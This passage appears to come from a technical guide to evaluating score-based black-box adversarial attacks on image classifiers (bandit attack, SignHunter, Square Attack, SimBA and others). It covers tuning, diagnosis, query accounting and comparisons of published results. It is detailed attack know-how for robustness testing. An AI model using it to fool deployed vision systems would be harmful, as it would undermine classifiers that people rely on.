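| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | ImageNet, l-infinity | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | ImageNet, l2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
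| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 20 |
| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | CIFAR-10, l2 | 12 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 20 |
| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | MNIST, l-infinity | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | MNIST, l2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

### What each bandit setting does

The image step h sets how far the image moves after each pair of queries. With the l-infinity values of Ilyas and colleagues, a coordinate can reach its limit of 0.05 in five rounds, when the latent vector is based on only five directions. The early moves are therefore nearly random, and the attack has to reverse many of them later. A coordinate needs ten rounds to cross from −0.05 to +0.05. A smaller step makes these reversals slower, but a larger one makes the carried-over estimate outdated sooner.

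NES moves the image much less per query than the bandit attack does. Under l-infinity, both take steps of 0.01, but NES takes only one step per 100 queries, so the bandit attack moves the image fifty times as far per query. Under l2, it moves the image about eight times as far. A tester who copies a step size from NES to the bandit attack should expect to retune it.

The latent learning rate η matters less than its range of published values suggests. Suppose the loss is linear, the latent vector v starts at zero and the attack doesn't rescale its probes. The corrections to v then don't depend on v, so a tenfold increase in η makes v ten times larger without changing its direction or signs. An l2 step uses only the direction of v and an l-infinity step uses only the signs, so the attack would produce the same images at any η.

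On a real network, η matters because v helps determine where the attack queries. A large η makes v long. In implementations that scale both probes to length 1, the difference between the two losses then shrinks in proportion to r/‖v‖. Under l-infinity, a large η also pushes the entries of v so close to ±1 that updates stop moving them.

Rounding can erase the l-infinity update when η is very small. For an ImageNet gradient of length 1, if tiling preserves a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the probes are unscaled, a typical entry of the correction is about 0.0008. This changes artanh(v) by a modest 0.08 per round at η = 100, but by only 8 × 10⁻⁸ at η = 0.0001. When v is zero, the exponentiated update in single precision loses changes smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a slightly smaller η or a slightly flatter loss would leave v at zero.

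The exploration length r and the probe δ determine how large a loss difference the attack has to measure. With unscaled probes, the difference is 2δr times the slope along the random direction. In the settings of Ilyas and colleagues, 2δr is 0.2 under l-infinity and 0.0002 under l2. Typical loss differences in the ImageNet example are about 0.007 under l-infinity and 0.000007 under l2, so rounding scores to four decimals would usually hide the l2 difference but not the l-infinity one.

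Choosing δr means trading off noise at small values against curvature at large ones. The probe size also multiplies v, which moves both queries away from the current image. Under l-infinity, when the entries of v approach ±1, an unscaled probe of 0.1 shifts every coordinate by about 0.1, twice the permitted radius. If the code scales the probes to length 1, the same setting moves a typical coordinate by only 0.0002, or a twentieth of a grey level. A published δ is therefore of little use until the tester knows whether the code scales the probes.

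Smaller tiles give the attack more latent entries to learn, while larger tiles limit the cosine similarity it can reach. The printed tile sizes of "6 px" and "50" are almost certainly the same setting, because dividing a 299-pixel image into a 50 by 50 grid gives tiles 5.98 pixels wide. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that the bandit attack's search space is 36 times smaller, which also fits tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. Tiles 50 pixels wide would make it 2,500 times smaller.

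On the same reading, the CIFAR-10 value of 20 means tiles 1.6 pixels wide and 1,200 latent entries. If 20 were a width in pixels, it would divide a 32-pixel image into about two tiles per side. For ImageNet, confusing the units in either direction makes the tiles too wide, because entering 6 as a grid size and entering 50 as a pixel width both produce tiles about 50 pixels wide instead of about 6. The tester can check by printing the shape of the latent vector, which should be 50 by 50 by 3.

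### What SignHunter leaves open

SignHunter fixes its probe at ε, so the user chooses only the starting vector, the flattening order and the loss. A poor starting vector or order slows the attack without causing a visible error. Rerunning the attack on a few images with a shuffled order is a quick way to test the order. If the shuffled runs need about as many queries, the original order wasn't helping.

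The large probe also makes SignHunter less sensitive to 8-bit input. Its l-infinity radius of 0.05 is 12.75 grey levels, whereas the unscaled bandit nudge changes a typical coordinate by about 0.3 levels under l-infinity and 0.0003 under l2. Rounding 12.75 up to 13 puts the image outside the permitted radius, so a test on 8-bit files should use 12 levels and report a radius of 12/255. Under l2, a radius of 5 spread evenly is about 2.5 levels per coordinate, and rounding this down to 2 uses only about four-fifths of the permitted length.

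An attack with few settings leaves less room for tuning errors, though it isn't necessarily strong. Square Attack has one free setting, the schedule for the fraction of pixels it changes. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) found that similar schedules gave about the same results, and that changing more squares per step barely reduced failures but significantly raised the average number of queries.

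### Choosing the loss and preserving its precision

Cross-entropy becomes very flat when the classifier is confident. With two classes, its slope with respect to the logit margin m is −1/(1 + eᵐ), which equals minus the probability of the wrong class. At a correct-class probability of 0.9999, lowering the margin by 0.1 raises the cross-entropy by only about 0.00001.

The choice of loss affects the two attacks differently. SignHunter uses only whether the loss fell, and with two classes that result is always the same for cross-entropy and the logit margin, apart from rounding. The bandit attack adds up corrections proportional to the slope of the loss. For the same margin slope, a correction under cross-entropy is 5,000 times smaller at a probability of 0.9999 than at 0.5, so later corrections dominate the latent vector. Under the logit margin, early and late corrections have equal weight.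 A bandit learning rate tuned for one loss therefore may not suit the other.

In single precision, the correct-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the other probabilities add up to less than about 0.00000003. Cross-entropy computed from that probability is then zero for every query. The margin can still be informative, because single precision can store the runner-up's tiny probability even when the correct class rounds to 1. The tester should compute it as

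$$m = \log p_y - \max_{j\ne y}\log p_j ,$$

which equals the difference between the logits. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, define the margin on the probabilities themselves. That version flattens out with confidence much as cross-entropy does. They also set it to zero after a misclassification, so an attack that continues past its first success gets no further guidance.

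Taking logarithms doesn't help if the service has already rounded the scores. With two classes and four decimals, any logit margin above about 9.9 appears as probabilities of 1.0000 and 0.0000. No formula can recover the lost difference, so the tester needs a probe large enough to change the rounded scores. SignHunter's large steps are an advantage here, although they can also fail on a very confident classifier.

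When logits or unrounded probabilities are available, the log-probability margin is the safer default because it also shows directly whether the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy is the fallback when the service returns only the correct class's score. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compare the two losses in their own attacks. In the public CIFAR-10 challenge, which provides only limited evidence, transferred PGD attacks left the model with 63.39% accuracy using cross-entropy and 64.38% using a margin-type loss.

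### When the settings decide the ranking

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly first tried the bandit attack with its published settings but found its performance suboptimal. They suggested that differences in software, models or input transformations were responsible. They then tuned the competing attacks on an artificial loss,

$$L(x) = -\|x-x^*\|_2^2 ,$$

where x* is a uniform mid-grey image. For each dataset and norm, they used 25 images and 1,000 queries per image.

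This loss is a poor guide to the learning rate because its slopes have the wrong size. For a pixel a quarter of the range away from mid-grey, the slope is 0.5 on the 0–1 scale and about 128 on the 0–255 scale. Switching from the 0–1 scale to the 0–255 scale makes the artificial loss's slope 255 times larger but a classifier's slope 255 times smaller, because one unit is now a much smaller change to the image. The ratio between the two slopes therefore changes by a factor of about 65,000. Of the three datasets, only CIFAR-10 used the 0–255 scale.

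On ImageNet, the retuned attack failed on 7% of images under l-infinity and 11% under l2, compared with 4.6% and 15.5% in the original paper. The samples and software differed, but the similar failure rates suggest that a millionfold change in η need not ruin an attack.

On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, the bandit attack failed on 95% of images, compared with 37% for NES. Its successes took only 432 queries on average, out of a budget of 10,000. This suggests that most runs stalled, because an attack that was merely slow should have kept succeeding on more images throughout the budget.

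Rounding could explain the stall. In the earlier example, where the gradient has length 1 on the 0–1 scale and tiling preserves a cosine similarity of 0.5, a typical l-infinity update at η = 0.0001 is about 0.0000000005 after conversion to the 0–255 scale. That is about fifty times too small to register in single precision, so the latent vector would stay at zero and the image would never change, or would only brighten if the code treats the sign of zero as positive. Single precision can store numbers this small in the additive l2 update, and under l2 the attack failed on only 39% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 67% for NES. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not state the arithmetic precision and double precision would avoid the problem.

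The bandit attack is unlikely to be generally weak on CIFAR-10, because it did better than NES in an independent test. Moon and colleagues tuned both attacks by grid search and ran them on an adversarially trained network. The bandit attack fooled the network on more images, and its successful attacks took a median of 459 queries, compared with 900 for NES. The network was harder to fool and the radius was smaller, at 8 grey levels instead of 12. The query budget was twice as large, but with a median of 459, most successes didn't need the extra queries. The 95% figure should therefore not count as evidence about the bandit attack itself.

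Settings can also fail to transfer between networks trained on the same dataset. Ilyas and colleagues tuned theirs on Inception v3 and reused them on ResNet-50 and VGG16, with these results. The last two columns are calculated from their figures and count each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Norm | Network | NES: failure rate | Bandit: failure rate | NES: mean queries | Bandit: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
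| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 2,290 | 1,040 |
| l-infinity | VGG16 | 10.5% | 8.4% | 1,730 | 1,180 |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 10.1% | 9.7% | 2,980 | 1,870 |
| l2 | VGG16 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 2,260 | 2,210 |

Ilyas and colleagues write that the bandit attack consistently outperforms NES on these networks, but on VGG16 under l2 it failed more often than NES. When it succeeded, it averaged 594 queries, against 1,244 for NES. Quick successes combined with many failures again suggest stalled runs, and a smaller image step would be a sensible first change. We can't tell from this experiment whether poor settings or a weaker prior on VGG16 caused the failures, because the researchers tuned neither attack for that network.

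In the same results, the bandit attack's mean query count for VGG16 under l2 is easy to misread. The paper reports a mean of 1,219 queries on the images that NES fooled, but this must include failed bandit runs, probably counted at the full budget. The failure rates imply that at least 71.2% of images were fooled by both attacks, and the bandit attack's mean on those images cannot exceed 691 queries.

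### Diagnosing a run on a model the tester holds

A tester with access to the model can separate faults in the gradient estimate from faults in the rest of the attack.

1. Run white-box PGD on about 20 correctly classified images, with the same norm and radius. Keep only the images it fools, because an image with no adversarial example inside the radius reveals nothing about the settings.
2. Replace the latent vector with the true gradient and run the image steps. If the attack now fails, look for an error in the step size, projection or success check.
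3. Draw 100 random directions and compare the measured slopes with the true ones. Repeat with several values of δ, and keep one from the range where the two agree.
4. Restore the full attack and plot the loss and the cosine similarity between the latent vector and the true gradient against the number of queries. For SignHunter, use the sign vector and also plot the share of flips kept in each round of blocks.

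Some images remain difficult even with good settings. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the classifier's decision boundary took more queries across a range of query-based attacks. A problem that appears on one image but not on others is therefore probably not caused by poor tuning.

Averaged curves can also mislead. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly kept each successful attack's final gradient estimate for the rest of the plot, so their average similarity levels off once most attacks have finished. The tester should plot unfinished runs separately.

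The restricted-search rule gives a rough target for the cosine similarity. With 6 by 6 tiles that preserve a similarity of 0.5, the bandit attack on a 299 by 299 image should reach about 0.04 after 100 queries and 0.13 after 1,000. A random latent vector would typically give about 0.006. The actual similarity may be lower than the target because the gradient changes direction as the attack alters the image.

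SignHunter keeps about 25% of its flips when the slopes in different parts of the image are unrelated, which is a useful reference for judging a run. Once the search has chosen the better orientation for a block, the block's total score is positive. If the scores of its two halves are unrelated and follow a bell curve, each half still has a one-in-four chance of being negative, in which case flipping it helps. Fewer halves need flipping when neighbouring slopes agree, and the share falls to about 17% at a correlation of 0.5 between the halves.

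| Attack | Pattern | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Loss flat and latent vector still zero | Saturated scores, or an update lost to rounding | Print both losses and the update; use the log-probability margin or a larger η |
| Bandit | Loss moves the wrong way and cosine is negative | Reversed sign in the update | Test the code on a linear loss |
| Bandit | Cosine rises but loss barely changes | Image step too small, or faulty projection | Print the distance from the original image |
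| Bandit | Loss rises, then stalls as cosine falls | Stale or saturated latent vector | Reduce h or η, or reset v to zero |
| Bandit | Loss jumps up and down while cosine stays positive | Image step too large | Halve h |
| Bandit | Cosine levels off early at a low value | Tiles too large | Tile the true gradient and measure its similarity to the original |
| SignHunter | Nearly every flip kept and loss constant | Saturated or rounded scores producing ties | Use logits or unrounded probabilities |
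| SignHunter | Almost no flips kept and cosine near zero | Noise in the scores | Submit the same image repeatedly |
| SignHunter | About a quarter of flips kept and slow progress | Random start, or an order that separates neighbours | Start from all ones and change the order |

SignHunter keeps few flips when the scores are noisy because it compares each new loss with the highest one so far. A single high value caused by noise can therefore block many useful flips. If the scores were pure noise, the nth loss would set a new record with probability 1/n, so the search would keep only about ten flips in 10,000 queries. Repeating a query shows whether the scores vary, but a defence that adds noise deliberately requires further tests.

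A tester can monitor the loss and the share of flips kept even when attacking a hidden model, because neither requires gradients. Without the cosine similarity, which does require gradients, a low share of kept flips is ambiguous, since either noise or strong agreement between neighbouring slopes can cause it. The recorded loss helps distinguish the two, because it soon stops rising under noise but usually keeps rising in a well-ordered search.

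## Counting queries and comparing attacks under each norm

Most papers report an attack's failure rate and its mean number of queries over successful runs. The mean can mislead when attacks fail at different rates. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared four attacks on ImageNet under l2, ZO-signSGD had the lowest mean, at 931 queries, but also the highest failure rate, at 52%.

Failing on difficult images can lower an attack's mean query count if the mean covers only successes. Suppose attack A fools 80 of 100 images in 500 queries each and uses up a 10,000-query budget on each of the other 20. Attack B also fools the 80 images in 500 queries each, and it fools the other 20 in 6,000 queries each. A's mean over successes is 500 and B's is 1,600, even though B fools more images and uses fewer queries in total.

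### Counting the failures

A failed run still uses the whole budget B. If f is the failure rate and m the mean over successes, the average cost per attacked image is

$$C = (1-f)\,m + fB .$$

For the example above, this gives 2,400 queries for A and 1,600 for B. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly use the same formula for their overall comparison, but their tables list only f and m. The table below applies it to their ImageNet results, which come from attacks on an Inception v3 network using 1,000 images, radii of 0.05 and 5, and a budget of 10,000 queries. The last column divides C by the success rate to give the number of queries per adversarial example found, which suits a tester who needs a certain number of examples and can move on to other images.

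| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures included | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | SignHunter | 2% | 579 | 767 | 783 |
| l-infinity | Bandit attack | 7% | 1,010 | 1,639 | 1,763 |
| l-infinity | ZO-signSGD | 23% | 1,055 | 3,112 | 4,042 |
| l-infinity | NES | 26% | 1,536 | 3,737 | 5,050 |
| l2 | Bandit attack | 11% | 1,636 | 2,556 | 2,871 |
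| l2 | SignHunter | 23% | 1,986 | 3,829 | 4,973 |
| l2 | NES | 42% | 1,394 | 5,008 | 8,635 |
| l2 | ZO-signSGD | 52% | 931 | 5,647 | 11,765 |

Under l2, counting failed attacks moves ZO-signSGD from first place to last and the bandit attack from third to first. These query counts are approximate because the published failure rates have only two decimals. For SignHunter under l-infinity, rounding alone could shift the count of 767 queries by about 47 in either direction.

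Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly claim in their abstract that SignHunter is 3.8 times less failure-prone than the earlier attacks combined and uses 2.5 times fewer queries. They do not define "combined", but taking the best earlier attack for each of the six pairs of dataset and norm reproduces the first figure, with average failure rates of 36% for the earlier attacks and 9.5% for SignHunter. The same method gives a ratio of about 2.7 for queries.

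On ImageNet alone, SignHunter has no such advantage. Averaged over the two norms, it failed on 12.5% of images and used 2,298 queries, while the bandit attack failed on 9% and used 2,097. The headline ratios therefore depend on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where poor tuning probably weakened some of the baselines. On MNIST under l-infinity, every earlier attack failed on at least 63% of images, even though the query budget is enough to estimate an image's full gradient twelve times, and a single step with only the most important gradient signs correct usually fools the same network.

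### Medians and success curves

A few difficult images can dominate a mean, so many papers also report the median. A median over successful attacks ignores failures, just as the mean does. It is better to take the median over all attacked images, counting each failure as more than the query budget. For ZO-signSGD under l2, this median is more than 10,000 queries because over half of the runs failed.

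A success curve shows more than either number. It plots S(q), the share of attacked images fooled within q queries, and one curve gives the failure rate and the median at every budget up to the largest one tested. It also gives the cost:

$$C = \sum_{q=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1-S(q)\bigr),$$

which is the area above the curve, because after q queries the tester is still paying for the share of images that remain unfooled.

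The curves for two attacks can cross, and then the better attack depends on the query budget. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found SignHunter at least as efficient as the other attacks at every success rate in five of their six settings. In the sixth, ImageNet under l2, the bandit attack became more efficient once the required success rate reached about 35%. SignHunter may still suit someone in that setting who only needs to show that a classifier is sometimes vulnerable, but the bandit attack is better for measuring how often the classifier fails.

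Mean query counts over successful attacks are not comparable between tests with different query budgets. Cutting the budget from 10,000 to 1,000 queries removes every success that needed more than 1,000, so the mean falls even though the attack is unchanged.

### Whether success checks count

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly count only the queries that return a loss. Their pseudocode checks the predicted class separately, and those checks do not appear in the tables.

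This makes no difference for SignHunter if the service returns all the scores, because SignHunter has already queried every image it keeps, and the same response contains both the loss and the class. The bandit attack, however, queries two probes and then moves the image to a third point that it hasn't queried. Checking that point takes another query, so an attack that checks every round sends three images for every two that the table counts.

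Under l2, adding these checks would raise the bandit attack's query count from 2,556 to about 3,833, nearly the same as SignHunter's 3,829. This assumes that failed runs still make 10,000 loss queries, plus 5,000 checks. The bandit attack's apparent advantage under l2 therefore depends on whether the tester counts the checks.

Checking for success every tenth round reduces the overhead from 50% to 5%, but a success may be noticed up to nine rounds late. NES gains little from checking less often, since one check per 100-query step adds only 1%. A tester comparing attacks should count every image submitted and apply the budget to that total.

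### Why SignHunter falls behind under l2

SignHunter changes every coordinate by the same amount, so on ImageNet the l2 radius of 5 allows a change of only about 0.0097 per coordinate, compared with 0.05 under l-infinity. For SignHunter, the l2 test is in effect an l-infinity test with a radius about five times smaller. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suggest reading their l2 plots as a measure of how SignHunter performs when ε shrinks.

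They attribute SignHunter's weaker l2 results to its having to change every pixel by the same amount. In their MNIST example, with a radius of 3, NES could change one pixel by 3, two pixels by 2.1 each, or ten by 0.9 each, while SignHunter has to change all 784 by about 0.1. The first two options are impossible because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attack must change at least nine pixels to use the full radius. The general point still holds, since an l2 attack can concentrate its changes on the pixels that matter most.

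If the loss is linear and every sign is correct, SignHunter's equal changes to all coordinates raise the loss by $(\varepsilon/\sqrt d)\sum_i|g_i|$, while the best l2 step raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The ratio of the two is the cosine similarity between the gradient $g$ and its sign vector. It is about 0.8 if the gradient's entries are normally distributed around zero, so SignHunter would lose only a fifth of the possible increase. If only a quarter of the entries were nonzero, with those still normally distributed, the ratio would fall to 0.4.

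After a few thousand queries, SignHunter has estimated few gradient signs reliably. Under l-infinity, each coordinate has its own limit, so changing one whose sign is uncertain doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Under l2, the limit applies to all the changes combined, so changing coordinates with uncertain signs leaves less room for useful changes. Unlike SignHunter, the bandit attack can keep the entries of its latent vector small where the evidence is weak.

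ZO-signSGD and NES provide a rough test of this explanation. In the l2 runs on ImageNet, both used 50 finite differences per step and a probe size of 0.1. Their steps were also about the same length, 2.07 for ZO-signSGD, which moved each coordinate by 0.004, and 2 for NES. The main difference was that ZO-signSGD kept only the signs of its gradient estimate. It failed on 52% of images, compared with 42% for NES, and it also failed more often under l2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under l-infinity, where both attacks step along signs, ZO-signSGD did as well as NES on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and slightly better on ImageNet.

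By the √(k/d) rule, making up for a factor of 0.8 in alignment takes about 1.6 times as many directions.

### Attacks that estimate no gradient

Ilyas and colleagues define the attacker's problem as gradient estimation. Others argue that estimating the gradient is unnecessary because the attacker only needs a misclassified image. The attacker can instead propose a change to the image, query the classifier with the changed image, and keep the change if the loss moves in the desired direction.

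If every proposal lies inside the permitted radius, every query could succeed. Large changes also survive rounding, and they let the attacker measure the desired effect directly instead of extrapolating from a slope. But accepting or rejecting a proposal uses only one bit of the answer, while a finite difference also records how much the loss changed. A search that relies on comparisons needs good proposals to make up for the lost information.

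Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly derive SignHunter as a way to estimate gradient signs, but when the probe size equals the radius, it is also a direct search over altered images.

**The Parsimonious attack**, the vertex search by Moon and colleagues, treats the problem as choosing a set. Let F(S) be the loss when the coordinates in S move by +ε and the rest by −ε. The attack looks for the set with the largest F. Greedy methods for this kind of problem work well when F is submodular, which means that adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one:

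$$F(A\cup\{i\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{i\})-F(B)\quad\text{for } A\subseteq B,\ i\notin B .$$

With diminishing returns, a gain measured earlier is an upper limit on the current gain, so the attack saves queries by remeasuring only the block at the top of its list. If that block's new gain is still larger than the old gains of the blocks below it, no other block can have a larger one.

A classifier's loss need not satisfy this condition. With the two-coordinate loss $\log(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$, raising one coordinate increases the loss more after the other has risen, so an old value can understate a block's current gain. The old ranking may still be right, because in this example both coordinates' slopes change by the same factor.

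**SimBA**, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), makes much smaller changes. It uses a fixed set of perpendicular directions of length 1, such as single coordinates or low-frequency wave patterns, and tries them in random order. For each direction, it adds a step α and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries −α, and if that also fails, it moves to the next direction.

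Because the directions are perpendicular, K accepted steps change the image by exactly α√K in l2 norm. With α = 0.2, the change reaches an l2 norm of 5 after 625 accepted steps. On a linear loss one of the two signs always works, so each accepted step takes 1.5 queries on average, and 625 steps take about 940.

The same assumption shows how good the resulting direction is. Each accepted step gains α times the size of one slope. For slopes that follow a bell curve, the cosine similarity between the total change and the gradient is about

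$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{K}{d}} .$$

With single coordinates as directions, SimBA is slightly less efficient than one-sided random directions at the same number of queries. Halving α quadruples the number of steps that fit inside the radius, which doubles the possible rise in loss but takes four times as many queries. The DCT version of SimBA, which uses wave patterns as directions, improves on this by restricting the search to a smaller space, much as tiling does for the bandit attack.

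**Square Attack** proposes changes to randomly placed squares. Its l-infinity version keeps nearly every coordinate at the limit, which would put it at the same disadvantage as SignHunter under l2. The l2 version by Andriushchenko and colleagues instead redistributes the change across the image while keeping its total l2 norm at the permitted radius. At each step it picks two square windows, erases the change in one, and uses the freed norm to build a larger change in the other, peaked near its centre. It keeps the result if the loss improves, and so finds where to concentrate the change.

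Square Attack's strict acceptance rule matters against an undefended classifier. Fu and colleagues tested the attack on WideResNet-50 with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, using only images the network had classified correctly. The strict rule, which never accepts a worse image, reduced accuracy to 1.6%. A version that sometimes accepted worse images, with a probability that fell over time, reduced it to 58.1%.

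### The search attacks' own comparisons

Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with the bandit attack on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They limited SimBA to 20,000 queries and reported a success rate of 98.6% with a mean of 1,665 queries. The DCT version reached 97.8% with a mean of 1,283 queries, and the bandit attack reached 80.5% with a mean of 5,251. The average l2 norm of the perturbations was 3.98 for SimBA, 3.06 for the DCT version, and 5.00 for the bandit attack.

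Andriushchenko and colleagues obtained a very different result for SimBA. The table gives their untargeted results on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries. In the last column, each failure again counts as 10,000 queries.

| Norm and radius | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Median queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.05 | Bandit attack | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1,260 |
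| l-infinity, 0.05 | Parsimonious attack | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | 860 |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 570 |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 230 |
| l2, 5 | Bandit attack | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 | 2,320 |
| l2, 5 | SimBA, DCT version | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 3,970 |
| l2, 5 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 1,730 |

Like ZO-signSGD, SimBA has the lowest mean query count over successes under l2 but uses the most queries overall. On ResNet-50, the network Guo and colleagues used, its failure rate in this test was 12.7%, about six times the rate they reported. The query budget was half as large as theirs, and the fixed radius of 5 may also rule out some changes that SimBA would otherwise make.

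Under l-infinity, the ratio of mean to median query count is large for every attack, from about three for the Parsimonious attack to eight for Square Attack. Most images are fooled after few queries, but a minority take thousands. Half of the images that Square Attack fooled took at most 24 queries, by which point it had changed only a few squares of its initial striped pattern. A strong starting pattern must therefore account for part of its speed.

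SignHunter's results here are close to those Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly published for the same architecture (a 2% failure rate and a mean of 579 queries), so weak settings are unlikely to explain its second place. Square Attack's mean query count over successful attacks was lower than SignHunter's by a factor of 2.4 on Inception v3, 1.8 on ResNet-50 and 3.1 on VGG-16. The comparison does not include SignHunter under l2.

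### Undefended classifiers in recent work

Testers can now use shared implementations of these attacks from *BlackboxBench*. Fu and colleagues cite its 2025 journal version as ranking Square Attack the strongest score-based attack by a wide margin, and they use only that attack in their experiments. They add that the bandit attack and SignHunter were too weak in initial tests to produce meaningful results in their setting, but they give no figures. Their setting includes defended classifiers, so this is weak evidence of how the attacks perform on ordinary ones.

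Javeri and colleagues ran all three attacks before applying their defence, with a budget of only 1,000 queries per image. The table combines those baselines with Fu and colleagues' results on undefended classifiers. Both groups used untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset and network | Norm and radius (0–1 scale) | Budget | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | Bandit attack | 98.0% |
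| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | SignHunter | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | Square Attack | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l2, 1.0 | 1,000 | Bandit attack | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l2, 1.0 | 1,000 | Square Attack | 87.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | Bandit attack | 87.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | Square Attack | 99.5% |
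| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | Bandit attack | 76.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | Square Attack | 97.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 2,500 | Square Attack | 98.4% |
| ImageNet, RegNet-Y | l-infinity, 0.05 | 2,500 | Square Attack | 96.9% |
| ImageNet, MaxViT-T | l-infinity, 0.05 | 2,500 | Square Attack | 84.9% |

Under l-infinity on CIFAR-10, the three success rates are too close to separate the attacks, but the query counts differ more. Successful runs took 112 queries on average for Square Attack, 186 for the bandit attack and 230 for SignHunter. With each failure counted as 1,000 queries, the averages are 118, 202 and 238. The bandit attack therefore used slightly fewer queries than SignHunter on the dataset where Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had reported a 95% failure rate for the bandit attack. It would have used more than SignHunter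 if its success checks were also counted.

On ImageNet, Square Attack clearly outperforms the bandit attack. For ResNet-50 under l-infinity, Square Attack uses about 140 queries with failures included, while the bandit attack uses about 350. A tester who is limited to few queries and has an l-infinity radius should therefore run Square Attack first.

For the l2 attacks on ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues list a radius of 1,275 for the bandit attack and 5 for Square Attack, but state that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since 1,275 is 5 × 255, it is probably the same radius of 5 expressed on the 0–255 scale. If the code applied 1,275 to 0–1 images, the bandit attack would have had no effective limit. Anyone reproducing the comparison should measure the l2 norm of the final perturbations.

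ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T are vision transformers, networks that use attention to relate distant parts of an image (MaxViT-T also uses convolutions). ViT-B/16 resisted the bandit attack better than ResNet-50 did, but Square Attack still fooled it on 97.9% of images. MaxViT-T withstood attack on 15.1% of its images, even with a budget two and a half times larger. The two evaluations used different samples and network weights, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone, but it does show that results on one transformer are a poor guide to results on another.

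### Six attacks inside a diffusion model

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a different ranking. They attack the latents of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. These latents are the generator's compressed representations of images, not the bandit attack's latent vector.

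Their method works as follows:

1. Convert the photograph into a partly noisy latent from which the generator can rebuild it in five steps.
2. Let a score-based attack alter this latent, using at most Q queries to the target classifier.
3. Remove some of the noise, and attack the new latent with another Q queries.
4. Repeat until all five steps are complete, then decode the final latent into an image.

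With six rounds of attack, Q = 60 allows 360 queries per image and Q = 120 allows 720. Each round limits the change to any latent coordinate to 0.1, but nothing limits the change to the pixels, so the results are not comparable with those of attacks limited to an l2 or l-infinity radius.

Chen and colleagues used this procedure with six attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven classifiers, with settings based on *BlackboxBench*. The classifiers averaged 89.4% accuracy before the attacks.

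| Attack on the latent | Accuracy left, 360 queries | Accuracy left, 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit attack | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Square Attack drops to fifth place, and ZO-signSGD, which did badly on pixels under l2, comes first. Repeating ZO-signSGD with three random seeds changed its average accuracy by about 0.3 points, so the gap between the two attacks is not noise, although the 0.5-point lead over NES at 720 queries might be noise.

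Chen and colleagues conclude that changing all latent coordinates at once works best at these budgets. A further explanation is the small search space, where random directions are much more efficient. For a 224-pixel image, this generator's latent has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 coordinates. By the √(k/d) rule, 60 random directions give a cosine similarity of about 0.14 in that space, compared with 0.015 on a 299 by 299 colour image.

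The procedure also suits the search attacks poorly. Each round starts a fresh attack on a latent that the generator has just altered, so Square Attack gets only 60 or 120 proposals per round. SimBA changes one coordinate per proposal, so it has little time to accumulate a useful change. The bandit attack may also have been at a disadvantage because its prior size of 28 equals the width of the latent, which suggests that it ran without tiling.

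At 360 queries, SignHunter and ZO-signSGD left the classifier with nearly the same accuracy, but SignHunter altered the images more. Its average LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's features, was 0.151, compared with 0.108 for ZO-signSGD. Without a limit on pixel change, a fair comparison has to include such a measure as well as accuracy.

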